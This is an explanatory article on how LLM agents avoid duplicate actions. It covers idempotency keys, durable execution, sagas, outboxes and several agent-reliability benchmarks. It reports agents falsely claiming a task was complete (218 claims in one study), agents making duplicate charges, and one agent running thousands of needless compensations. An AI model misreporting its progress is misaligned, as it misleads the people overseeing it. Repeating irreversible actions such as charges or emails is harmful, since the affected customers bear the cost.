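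## How should an idempotency key be chosen when a model writes the request?

An idempotency key works only if every attempt at a charge carries the same key and no other charge uses it. A retry with a new key can charge the customer twice. If two separate charges share a key, the service performs the first and returns the first receipt for the second, so the company collects one payment but its agent reports two. Li's agents readily used keys when services offered them, and most of their remaining duplicates occurred because the first attempt had no key.

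Ordinary programs rarely change a key by accident, because a retry runs the same code on the same variables. A model writes the call again on each retry. It may reword an argument, reorder the fields, round a number differently or add a field, as tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) explains.

### Four ways to make a key

| How the software makes the key | The model rewords its retry | The customer makes two separate $20 purchases | The model forgets the first attempt and repeats it |
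| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random value for each tool call | New key, duplicate | Two keys, both charges go through | New key, duplicate |
| Hash of the arguments | New key, duplicate | One key, second charge suppressed | Same key only if the arguments match exactly |
| Hash of the arguments and a time window | New key, duplicate | Second charge suppressed if both fall in one window | Same key only if the arguments and the window match |
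| Identifier that the harness fixes when it plans the step | Same key, no duplicate | Two keys, both charges go through | Same key if the harness can match the call to the step |

A random idempotency key generated for each tool call prevents duplicates only when the network library resends the request, because a call that the model writes again gets a new key.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, and even a slightly different text almost always gives a different one. Suppose an agent emails a customer "your payment is overdue", gets a timeout, and writes "your payment is now overdue" on the second attempt. The hashes differ, so the mail service sends both emails. Sorting the fields and writing numbers in one format before hashing removes some accidental differences, but not differences in wording.

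Hashes can also give two separate requests the same key. If a customer buys a $20 gift card in the morning and another in the afternoon, both charges have the same customer number and amount, and therefore the same hash. The service returns the morning's receipt instead of making the second charge, so the company gives away the second card for free.

AWS recommends making the key by hashing the workflow identifier, the task type and the request body together. The workflow identifier gives the two gift card purchases different keys if each has its own workflow, but not if one agent run handles both. The key still changes if the model rewrites the body on a retry, so this method works best if the harness saves the first version and hashes that.

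Adding a time window to the hash lets the same charge happen again later. With one-minute windows, though, an attempt at 11:59:58 and its retry at 12:00:03 fall in different windows and get different keys. If attempts start at random moments, the chance that a boundary separates an attempt from its retry is

gap between the attempts ÷ length of the window

as long as the gap is shorter than the window. A retry after five seconds gets a new key one time in twelve, and a retry after a 30-second timeout gets one half the time. One-hour windows reduce the second figure to under 1%, but they suppress any identical purchase within the same hour. No length avoids both errors, because a retry can come later than a genuine second purchase would.

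*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a system of 85 tools for running a chain of stores, in which the key is a hash of only some of the arguments. Each tool's definition lists the fields to include. If the same key comes back within a set period, 24 hours by default, the tool returns the first result. A billing tool could include the invoice number and leave out the description, so that rewording the description doesn't change the key. But the tool's author has to decide in advance what makes two requests the same. If a repair tool's key contained only the store and the category, a second broken machine on the same day would not get its own ticket.

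The system's tools also accept descriptions such as "downtown branch" instead of a store number. The model may describe the same store differently next time, so the key would have to use the store number that the tool finds. Pan and Hou compared the whole redesign with a conventional interface on 50 tasks, and success rose from 64% to 88%. They didn't measure duplicates, so the result provides no evidence about the key rule.

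### Fixing the key before the first attempt

In the fourth method, the harness chooses the key instead of the model. Before the first attempt, it creates a key for the planned step and saves it with the exact request. On every retry, it sends the saved request and key, and discards any new wording or key from the model.

The key can be random or derived from the task. AWS warns against making a new random key at the time of the retry, while *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, recommends random keys. The two are compatible because the harness can make a random key once and save it for retries. Jena and colleagues also warn that an attacker who guesses another client's key may be able to fetch that client's stored response. A key that consists of something like an invoice number is easier to guess. However, a second process can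 recompute a derived key without access to the first one's storage.

It is still difficult to tell whether a new tool call belongs to a step that already has a key. A program with a fixed sequence of steps can track which step it is on, but in a free-running loop the harness has to work out what each tool call is for. It could ask the model to name the step, but a model that has lost part of its history may name the wrong one or start a new one. tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send* (2026) recommends putting the key in the tool layer instead of the prompt, because even a well-behaved model repeats calls after its context has been cut.

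It's safer to derive the key from a business record that outlasts the conversation. Suppose the harness builds the key for the $120 charge from the action "collect payment", the invoice number and an instalment number. If the model tries to charge the card again sixty turns later, after the first payment has dropped out of its history, the harness computes the same key and the billing service returns the old receipt. A second agent that picks up the invoice gets the same key. An idempotency key can therefore stop some semantic failures if it identifies the debt and not just the tool call.

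This protection lasts only as long as the service keeps the key, which for many Stripe requests may be 24 hours. After that, the harness needs its own record of paid invoices. Someone also has to define when a second charge is legitimate. If the company refunds the first payment and reopens the invoice, the next charge needs a new instalment number. A charge also needs a new number if Stripe has stored a server error under the old key, but only once a read-back shows that no payment went through. A key for one invoice doesn't block other requests that the agent shouldn't make, such as a charge for an invoice it created by mistake.

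In *Idempotency Is Not Optional in LLM Pipelines*, Pan proposes another way to match calls to intentions: comparing their meaning. The harness converts each tool call into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and treats two calls as duplicates if their similarity exceeds a threshold, typically 0.9 for near-identical calls or 0.85 for equivalent ones. This would probably catch the reworded email. But it could also match calls that aren't duplicates, since two separate $20 purchases can produce identical calls and reminders to two customers may differ only in a name. Pan reports that such filters match 20–45% of real agent traffic, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the matches were correct. If a payment request exceeds the threshold, it is better to ask someone about it than to drop it.

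### Retrying for the same result and sampling for a better one

Pan's blog post also distinguishes two kinds of repetition that many agent programs control with a single "maximum retries" setting. A retry after a network fault is meant to retrieve the result of work the program already requested. When a model returns a badly formatted or otherwise unusable answer, the program needs a different one, so it samples the model again, usually with the error added to the prompt.

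A network retry must keep its key so that it gets the stored result. A new sample needs a new key, because otherwise the service returns the same unusable answer every time. Pan suggests adding a retry count or a hash of the previous error to the key for each new sample. In LIMBO, an agent added a similar suffix, "-retry1", to the key of an action it was sending a second time, which caused a duplicate.

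An agent that writes and sends a reminder email should use one key to generate the draft and another to send it. If the connection drops while a model is writing the draft, the program retries with the same drafting key. If the draft is too long, the program requests another with a new drafting key. The sending key stays the same throughout.

Once the harness has tried to send a draft, the draft must stay unchanged until the harness confirms whether the email went out. Sending a revised version under the old key may trigger an error because the content no longer matches, while using a new key may result in the customer receiving a second email. If the mail service definitely refused the first version, for instance because of an invalid address, the model can correct it and the harness can send the correction under a new key. If the first version went out with a mistake, a follow-up email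 is a new intention with its own key.

### What the Verified Tool Calls experiment shows

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tested a wrapper that combines keys with read-backs. The wrapper computes each key as

k = hash(agent ID, action type, payload, time bucket)

where the payload is the content of the request and the time bucket is a window like those above. The paper doesn't specify how long the window is. For a retry by the wrapper itself, this doesn't matter, because the wrapper computes the key once and reuses it. If the model calls the tool again, the wrapper computes a new key, and both the payload and the time bucket may have changed. Because the agent ID is part of the hash, a second agent that takes over the task would also get a different key.

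The researchers gave Google's Gemini Flash-Lite two tasks in a simulated environment. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark the record as recorded. The chance of a timeout after the tool received a request was 5%, 20% or 35%, depending on the fault level. The simulation also produced delayed lookups, partial writes and conflicts. Each figure in the table comes from 25 runs.

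| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicates, without and with the wrapper | Successful runs, without and with the wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activate customer | Low | 20%, 0% | 92%, 100% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44%, 16% | 84%, 100% |
| Activate customer | High | 72%, 20% | 64%, 100% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52%, 16% | 96%, 96% |
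| Record invoice | High | 76%, 20% | 96%, 100% |

Success rates alone can mislead. On the invoice task at the high fault level, the unwrapped agent succeeded in 96% of runs, but 76% of runs contained a duplicate.

The comparison favours the wrapper because the unwrapped agent's prompt told it to retry failed calls directly, without checking or using keys, so the result mostly shows how much harm blind retries do. The researchers also compared three versions on the customer task at the medium fault level. Retrying without checks led to duplicates in about 42% of runs, checking without retrying in 20%, and the full wrapper in 28%. The researchers regard the last two results as comparable and attribute most of the benefit to checking.

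No version used keys without checks, so the experiment can't show how well the key formula works on its own. The remaining duplicates are a reason to doubt that it works. If the simulated tools had enforced one stable key for each action, the wrapper's retries could not have added any duplicates, so either the tools didn't enforce the keys or the keys changed between attempts.

### When the model has two keys to choose from

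A harness that leaves the key to the model also depends on the model picking the right one. Liu and colleagues tested this in RetryBench, beginning with a rule for when a retry is justified:

AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) or, for every w in W(o, c), Terminal(w) and EffectFree(w)

Here *a* is the proposed retry, *o* is what the agent has observed, *c* is what the service guarantees, and W is the set of situations consistent with *o* and *c*. The first condition holds if the retry carries a key that the service will honour for this request. The second holds if, in every situation in W, the first attempt has ended and had no effect. After a timeout on the $120 charge, an empty lookup doesn't meet the second condition, because the charge may still be in progress. So only a retry with the original key is justified, and a retry without it counts as unsupported even if it does no harm.

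Each test gave a model one decision about a software task, such as creating an issue or posting a review comment. The request had timed out, and a lookup that might be out of date showed nothing. The prompt gave the original key and explained how keys worked. Retrying with that key was always safe and always completed the task. Some prompts added a line with a second, invalid key. Liu and colleagues note that in practice a stray key could come from a tool log or a retrieved example. The table shows 40 decisions by GPT-5.6 Luna for each version of the line.

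| Description of the second key | Used the valid key | Used the invalid key | Left the task unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the valid key in all 40 decisions for each version. Luna's result held with other wordings. It used the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions with three other descriptions that included "recovery key", and in 113 of 120 with three other neutral descriptions.

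Luna left the task unresolved more often than it used the wrong key. With the label "not a recommendation", it never used a wrong key, but it still left the task unresolved in 18 of 40 cases where a safe retry was available.

The models answered with reasoning turned off and had only one decision to make, and the keys had simple names such as "key-A". Luna might do better with reasoning turned on, or worse with long random strings. Either way, it is safer to hide the keys from the model and let it decide only whether to retry. Even that decision can depend on the order of the options. In a second experiment without keys, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was listed first. Under the rule above, all of those retries were unsupported.

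### What agent tools and payment interfaces offer

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for describing and calling tools. A tool's developer can set idempotentHint to true to declare that repeating a call with the same arguments is safe; the default is false. A blog post about such settings gives "safe to retry on failure" as an example of how a client might interpret the hint (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

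The hint is either true or false and doesn't supply a key. It suits a tool that sets a ticket's status to "closed", but it can't help a payment tool distinguish a retry from a second purchase with the same arguments, and it doesn't cover a reworded retry. It may also be wrong. The protocol requires clients to distrust hints from servers they don't trust, and Munjal's slides for an MCP developer conference show a refund tool falsely marked as idempotent. Nothing in the protocol would detect the false hint.

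In March 2026, *wip* (MarlzRana, 2026), a proposed change to MCP's Python library, would have added an idempotency key to tool calls and reused the key after timeouts. A maintainer closed the proposal the same day because the library can't add fields that the specification lacks. The project had deferred idempotency keys to a future proposal, which nobody had yet filed.

The Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026 still shows tool calls without an idempotency key. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives each call a request number, but this can't replace a key because the client has to send the call again under a different number if the server pauses it to ask the user for information. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that resuming a call is therefore a retry, and the server's own code determines whether the work happens twice. It quotes security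 guidance from a US intelligence agency, the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), as stating that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". According to Model Context Protocol's list of changes (2026), the July revision also removed sessions, so a server can't recognise a retry by its session.

A tool's developer can still add a key as an ordinary argument. The model would then fill it in, with the risks RetryBench found, unless the harness overwrites it. Li proposes that MCP define a standard key argument for non-idempotent tools, along with a status lookup for every write and documented limits on delays.

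MCP groups API failures with invalid inputs, as errors that a model can use to "self-correct and retry with adjusted parameters". This is good advice for a date in the wrong format, but when a failure leaves it unclear whether an email was sent, adjusting the parameters can change the hash and send a second one.

For ordinary web services, the draft by Jena and colleagues would standardise a request header named Idempotency-Key. The version of 22 October 2026 is still a working draft and expires in April 2027, although Pan describes the header as already part of the HTTP standard. The draft forbids reusing a key with different content and recommends error codes for a missing key (400), a request still in progress (409) and changed content (422). It also recommends that services publish how long they keep keys.

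The draft also lets a service compare only selected fields to check whether the content has changed. That would suit agents, since a billing service could require the same customer and amount but ignore a reworded description. But services don't have to do this, and they don't all accept the key in the same place. Stripe and Adyen use a header called Idempotency-Key, PayPal uses one called PayPal-Request-Id, and Square puts the key in the request body. A harness therefore needs separate instructions for each service.

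Boson Protocol, a system that lets agents buy goods using a blockchain, has stricter rules. Its *Idempotency & retry* tells developers to create a key for every call that changes something and save it before making the call. The key for a purchase combines the offer, the buyer's address and the number of the intended exchange. The number distinguishes a second purchase of the same item from a retry of the first, which a hash of the offer and the buyer could not do. After a timeout, the agent looks up the key in its own records or checks the state of the blockchain. These rules protect the buyer only if the developer follows them.

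### When the service accepts no key

A service may ignore a key without returning an error. Jena and colleagues warn that a client can't assume a server will respect the header unless it knows beforehand that the server does. A harness should therefore keep a list of services that document support for keys, and treat writes to any other service as unsafe to repeat.

Sometimes the harness can choose an operation designed to be idempotent. HTTP's PUT method stores a record at an address the client names, whereas POST usually creates a new record. If a ticket service supports PUT and the harness picks the ticket's identifier when it plans the step, a retry overwrites the same ticket instead of adding another. A late retry could still overwrite changes someone made in the meantime, so this works best for records that nobody else edits.

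Emails and many payments offer no such operation. The harness can put its own identifier in a field that the service stores, such as a payment reference, and search for it after a timeout. Searching for an exact identifier is more reliable than comparing amounts or wording, but an empty result doesn't rule out a request that is still on its way. *Verified Tool Calls* says that without keys its checks offer only "best effort protection".

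The harness can also enforce the key itself by recording it before sending the request and blocking any further request for the same step unless it has proof that the first one failed. This stops repeats that start with the model, including those caused by a shortened history, but not redeliveries. If a lookup doesn't show whether a timed-out payment went through, the harness has to leave it marked as unknown and ask someone who can check with the provider.

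## Can crash recovery and undo make repeated steps harmless?

A harness that records each request before sending it can also use the record after a crash. Durable execution extends this idea to a whole run by saving the result of every completed step, so a restarted program continues after the last saved one. This prevents most repeats after a crash, but it can't determine whether the step under way at the time finished. It also doesn't help when a task fails halfway, with some bookings made and others refused. To handle such failures, engineers either reverse the finished steps or hold actions back until the whole task is ready.

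### How a restart replays the record

Ewen, van Dongen and Shilman (2025), in *Durable AI Loops*, explain the mechanism using Restate, a durable execution tool that their company sells. The developer wraps each model call and tool call in a durable step, and Restate writes each result to a journal. After a crash, the program runs again from the top, but at each step with a saved result, it uses that result instead of repeating the work.

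Suppose the invoice agent crashes while emailing a receipt for the $120 charge.

| Step | In the journal | What the restarted program does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the model what to do | "Charge the card $120" | Reuses the saved reply |
| Charge the card | The receipt | Reuses the saved receipt |
| Ask the model what to do next | The text of an email | Reuses the saved text |
| Send the email | No result | Has to decide whether to send it |

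The journal has to include the model's replies because a model can produce different replies to the same prompt. If the restarted program called the model again, the new plan might contain two payments of $60, and the saved receipt would no longer match any step. Parallel tool calls cause a similar problem because they may finish in a different order on each run. Restate doesn't support them without extra code, and Ewen and colleagues advise wrapping them in a single tool.

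Replay also preserves the model's mistakes. If the model charged an invoice twice before the crash, the journal contains two valid receipts and the restarted run continues from there. An agent that was repeating the same steps resumes with the same history and may well keep repeating them. Durable execution removes one cause of semantic failure, because a crash no longer erases the agent's record of what it has done. It doesn't help when the harness shortens the history to fit the model's context window.

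### A crash between the email and the record

In the last row of the table, the program may have crashed just before it requested the email or just after the mail service sent it. The journal is the same in both cases. AWS lets the developer choose what its durable execution software does next.

The default is at-least-once, which reruns the interrupted step. If that step emails a customer, the customer may get two emails. Under at-most-once, the software records that a step has begun before running it. If it finds that record without a result after a crash, it raises an error instead of rerunning the step. If the crash happened before the email was sent, the customer gets no email.

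Each setting covers only one attempt, so a retry rule that treats the interruption as an ordinary failure will start another attempt, even under at-most-once. For actions like card charges, AWS therefore combines at-most-once with a rule against retries. Its documentation in one place describes this combination as running the step exactly once, but if the software crashes just after saving the note, the step never runs.

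If the mail service accepts idempotency keys, the program can save a key in an earlier step and run the sending step with at-least-once execution, so that the email is sent only once even if the step repeats. A company that owns the database can get the same result by inserting a record only if no record with that identifier exists.

*UndoBench* provides some evidence that a record on the agent's side achieves little on its own. In 12 simulated business tasks, a service made a change but its reply got lost. One recovery method kept a journal of attempted changes but couldn't query the services and had no undo actions. It recovered from 43.9% of the faults, compared with 42.8% for a method that simply retried, a difference well within the margin of error.

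### Undoing a half-finished booking

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the saga in 1987 for database work that takes too long to run as one transaction. A saga splits the work into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensation, a later action that repairs the step's effect without erasing the fact that it happened. If a step fails, the software runs the compensations for the steps completed before it, starting with the most recent.

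Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, then tries to book a car, but the car company has none left. The harness cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight.

The formula works only if the failed step had no effect, which is true when the car company refuses the booking. If the booking times out, the car may have been reserved anyway. The harness then cancels the hotel and the flight, which could leave the traveller paying for a car they no longer need. Cancelling the car as well is safer, but a delayed booking request may still arrive after the cancellation and reserve a car.

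A compensation is also a request that can fail. Zhu and colleagues point out that a timeout during a compensation leaves a new ambiguous outcome to resolve. A refund retried without its own idempotency key may pay the customer twice. The chance of an unclear result also grows with the number of steps. If each cancellation independently had a 5% chance of an unclear result, undoing five steps would leave at least one 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

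Other effects can't be reversed. A hotel may refund a room but keep a cancellation fee. If the agent has already emailed the traveller's colleagues, it can send a correction, but some of them will have read the first message and made plans.

A saga also compensates only when something reports a failure. When an agent charges an invoice a second time because it has forgotten the first payment, both charges succeed and no compensation runs. A refund helps once a person notices the duplicate, but noticing it is harder than issuing the refund.

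### Agents that work out their own undo steps

In a conventional saga, a programmer lists the steps and compensations in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the software has to find a compensation for whatever the agent has done.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) has models draw up a plan and then turn it into a saga. The system stores each step's inputs, results and reasons, along with a graph of which steps depend on which. Separate validation agents check the outputs, and a serious failure triggers compensations in the order set by the graph.

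Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four planning problems, alongside four models working alone. In one problem, a family must coordinate airport pickups and cooking for a 6 p.m. Thanksgiving dinner, then one flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and moved dinner to 6:30, although the prompt ruled out all three. SagaLLM gave the travel and cooking constraints to two small validation agents, so that neither had to keep track of a long conversation. This case is good evidence for checking plans separately, but it provides little evidence about compensation because rearranging a dinner schedule has no side effects to reverse.

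*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent act step by step while ordinary software logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries errors that look temporary, then prompts a model for an alternative tool, and finally undoes the logged actions in reverse order. It adds a summary to the agent's history so the model has a record of what happened. The action that undoes each call, called its compensation, can come from the developer's settings, the tools' descriptions or a model.

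Two parts of this design could cause harm. RAC retries before checking whether the first attempt took effect, so a car booking that timed out could become two bookings, and an alternative tool could add a third at another company. RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it, which is correct for a web search but not for sending an email.

Perera and colleagues added three tasks in which something goes wrong that the prompt doesn't mention. The table shows successes in three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

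| Task | Agent told to recover from failures | SagaLLM | RAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail permanently | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Book flights for three people when the third booking always fails | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With GPT-5.4, RAC succeeded in all six scheduling runs, but no system succeeded in any run of the flight task, the only one designed to require undoing several successful actions. Three runs per task are too few to rank the systems firmly, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code before it would run.

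Undo can also cause runaway repetition. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on tokens and planning rounds, SagaLLM replanned ten times on the permanent failure task. It used five million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. RAC carried out 15 compensations on the flight task, though a single run needs only two cancellations. After each rollback, RAC returns control to the model, which can try the same bookings again. A limit on retries of one call wouldn't stop this cycle, because each booking and each cancellation succeeds.

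### Holding actions back

An agent doesn't need to compensate for an email it hasn't sent yet, so several systems separate the agent's decision to act from the moment the action takes effect.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone. For a holiday booking, Atomix reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately, because the agent needs real confirmations and the reservations can be cancelled later. It holds the confirmation email, tells the agent that the email is queued, and sends it once every booking succeeds. If one booking fails, Atomix cancels the others and discards the email.

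Atomix also checks that no earlier work could still interfere. Each transaction T gets a number e(T), and later transactions get higher numbers. For every resource r that T reads or changes, such as a customer's order, Atomix tracks how far earlier work has finished, which it calls the frontier. It commits T only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every such r

Suppose transaction 7 cancels an order while transaction 8 changes its delivery address. Transaction 8 has to wait until the frontier for that order reaches 8, meaning transaction 7 has finished. Transaction 7 has changed the order since transaction 8 read it, so Atomix aborts transaction 8 and the agent has to start that part again. This could also stop two agents that pick up the same unpaid invoice from both paying it, if the developer lists the invoice as a resource and Atomix holds the charge until commit.

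Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with their own versions of other recovery methods. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 handled 30 simulated retail tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks without leftovers or duplicates. Replay from a saved checkpoint finished 53%, a statistical tie, and every other method finished 7% or less.

The methods differed more when a task failed after the agent had tried to send an email. The researchers caused the failure in five ways, 100 times each.

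| Method | Emails that went out despite the failure |
| --- | --- |
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 of 500 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly marked as reversible | 300 of 500 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |

Two older methods also let no emails through, but each needed custom code for the email tool. The percentages depend heavily on which five failures the researchers chose, since compensation let emails through under four of them and replay under two. The order of the methods still makes sense, because only holding the email can stop people from receiving it. The third row shows how much depends on the developer labelling each tool correctly.

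*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back more of an agent's actions. It makes file changes in a shadow copy of the workspace and puts external actions in an outbox. It tracks which results each action draws on and checks the whole task before releasing anything. For example, if an agent reads a log that contains a password, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues, these routine steps could together leak the password.

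Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows with risks of this kind. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45, versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. This is limited evidence for Cordon, because the workflows cover the kinds of risk its rules address, such as leaked secrets and mass deletions. None tests repeated payments. In a separate test of scripted mistakes, Cordon restored the files in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Resetting with Git, a standard version-tracking tool, and deleting untracked files worked in 12 trials and failed in three, because Git doesn't restore every file permission.

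An outbox can help with semantic failures because it lets software compare actions before they take effect. If one task has queued two charges for the same invoice, a rule against duplicate charges could stop the second. Someone has to write the rule, and it won't catch a charge that an earlier task has already released.

Some actions can't wait in an outbox. If the agent needs a payment's receipt number for its next step, the harness has to make the payment first. Releasing an action also brings back the original gap, since the software can crash after sending an email but before recording it. Cordon then resends the email only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves the case for a person to review.

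Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, apply a similar idea to agents that analyse data. Their agent explores the data, runs code and validates the result, and it saves only validated updates. One check compares the model's confidence in its code with and without the evidence it has gathered. They compute confidence as

exp((log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, or piece of text. If the evidence barely changes this number, the code probably doesn't rest on it, and the agent tries again. Sun and colleagues report a 10.6% improvement over leading agents, including Claude Code, on data analysis benchmarks.

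That figure measures the quality of answers, not duplicate actions. The agent also removes failed attempts from its memory, which is sensible when they changed only temporary files. But if a failed attempt had sent an email, removing that attempt from memory would make the agent more likely to send a second one.

| System | What it holds back | What it checks | What it reverses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
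| SagaLLM | Nothing once booking starts | Each step's output and the constraints between steps | Finished steps, following their dependencies |
| RAC | Nothing | Tool errors, plus any checks the developer adds | Logged actions with a known compensation |
| Atomix | Irreversible actions, and changes it can delay | Whether earlier work on the same resources has finished | Reversible actions that have already run |
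| Cordon | File changes and external actions | Data flow, permissions and pending actions across the task | File changes |
| Agentic Transaction | Updates to the workspace and memory | Errors, confidence and the model's own review | Failed attempts in the workspace |

### What works with any service

Some of these protections work even if the outside service knows nothing about them. Others depend on features that only the service can provide.

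| Protection | Works with any service? | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished steps don't run again after a crash | Yes | A saved result for each step |
| The harness can drop an action before sending it | Yes | A task that can continue without the action's result |
| Local files return to their earlier state | Yes | Software that tracks every change |
| An action interrupted by a crash takes effect exactly once | No | An idempotency key, or a lookup that shows the final outcome |
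| The harness can reverse a completed action | No | A cancellation or refund that is safe to request twice |
| Two irreversible actions either both happen or neither does | No | Services that let the client prepare an action and confirm it later |

Even the first three protections work only if every action passes through the software. An agent that can also run its own scripts may send an email that never enters the outbox.

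Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge the last limitation in Atomix. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, such as a bank transfer and an email, Atomix performs them one after the other. If the first succeeds and the second keeps failing, Atomix stops and records which one went through.

### Task skill and recovery skill

An agent that usually completes its tasks may still recover badly when something fails. To separate the two skills, *UndoBench* runs each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. Its main measure counts recoveries only among tasks that the agent completed in the normal run:

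recovery rate = tasks completed in both runs ÷ tasks completed in the normal run

In 2,880 pairs of runs, two small Llama models completed 84% of the normal runs. When a reply was lost, they recovered in 47% of the tasks they had shown they could do. If the recovery rate included other tasks, it would count tasks the models could never do as failed recoveries. One file storage task would have been counted this way in every run.

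Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of normal runs but recovered in only 21% when the recovery method was to retry. Much of this result probably reflects the retry rule, which resends a failed call up to three times whichever model is running, so it doesn't show that capable models recover badly when left to themselves. In LIMBO, where models could check before repeating an action, frontier models hardly ever repeated one after a lost reply.

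*UndoBench* also shows that the right recovery method depends on when the fault occurs. The table gives recovery rates for the two newer models on four tasks that involve several changes.

| When the fault occurs | Retry | Retry with a key | Check, then retry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any change | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the changes | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the changes, before the reply | 43% | 46% | 75% |

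The keys made little difference in the last row because none of these four services used them to remove duplicates. The case in the middle row is harder to solve because a key can't repair a change that stopped halfway.

Checking the system's state first helped in only one of the four tasks. There, the agent found that a new cloud service already existed, so it skipped creating it and moved the traffic over. In another task, checking didn't help because an interrupted Git operation had left a lock file that blocked every further attempt, and the recovery method had no permitted way to remove it.

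*UndoBench* left sagas and checkpoint restoration out of its main comparison. Its agents had no list of undo actions, and nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service and restore it later.

### Choosing what to do next

After a partial failure, an agent may have to choose between checking, waiting, retrying, undoing a step, continuing with other work and asking a person. Zhu and colleagues built a planner for this choice. It keeps a list of every situation that fits the evidence so far and rejects any action that would cause a new violation, such as a duplicate, in any of them. It then looks up to six decisions ahead to find which of the remaining actions are most likely to complete the task.

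The planner certifies a task as complete only if the goal is met in every situation still on the list and no request still in transit could spoil the result. An agent can therefore reach its goal without being able to certify that it has.

Zhu and colleagues tested two local models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 29 simulated cases each. One version of the prompt gave the model evidence about what had happened, and the other added the planner's recommended next action. The same filter blocked unsafe actions in both versions.

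| | Evidence only | Evidence and planner's advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified completions, of 58 | 9 | 30 |
| Goal actually met, of 58 | 15 | 33 |
| Unsafe proposals that the filter blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims that the task was complete | 218 | 76 |

The advice clearly helped these models, but the planner had far more information than a real harness would. Zhu and colleagues gave it a complete list of how each service might respond, including how late a request could take effect. They also tested the system on the same 19 types of task they had used to develop it, and in 11 of those types the advice did not change the number of certified completions.

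The models may not have needed a planner to get good advice. In a separate test of 37 cases without language models, the planner certified 28 completions, and so did three simpler methods, including one that followed fixed rules such as checking before retrying. The planner spent slightly less on simulated service fees than another set of rules did (188 units compared with 192), but took 9.5 seconds of computing time instead of 0.14. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether advice from the simple rules would have helped the models as much.

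None of the methods could certify the three cases in which the service offered no way to look up the result. In one of these cases the action had gone through, but neither the planner nor the rules had any evidence of it.

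## Why do agents repeat themselves when nothing in the network has failed?

An agent can repeat itself even when every request arrives and every reply comes back. The cause may be how the model generates text, feedback that gives it no reason to stop, another agent that keeps answering, training that rewards persistence, or a person who wants the agent to loop. How long the repetition lasts also depends on the harness. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) points out that a loop can run forever unless it has an effective bound, meaning a limit that applies to the whole repeated path whatever the model chooses.

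### How a model's own text leads it in circles

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of each possible next token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own. In 2022, Xu, Liu and colleagues showed that repetition can therefore reinforce itself. According to Gumaan's summary of their result in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), each further copy of a sentence in the context raises the chance that the model will write it again.

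Better training data made this rarer in ordinary chat models, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if a passage of about 30 words appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, where a model nearly always picks the most likely token, one 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Another small model looped in 30% of responses, while the larger model it had learned to imitate looped in 4%. A perfect imitator would loop as rarely as the model it copied, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning.

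They explain one kind of loop as a way of avoiding a hard step. Suppose a teacher model takes the correct next step in a proof 90% of the time and restates a known fact the other 10%. Its student learns easily when to restate a fact, but can't tell which of ten plausible steps is the correct one in a given proof. If the teacher restates with probability p and the student confuses n steps, training gives the student these probabilities:

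restating the fact = p = 10%

each possible next step = (1 − p) / n = 90% / 10 = 9%

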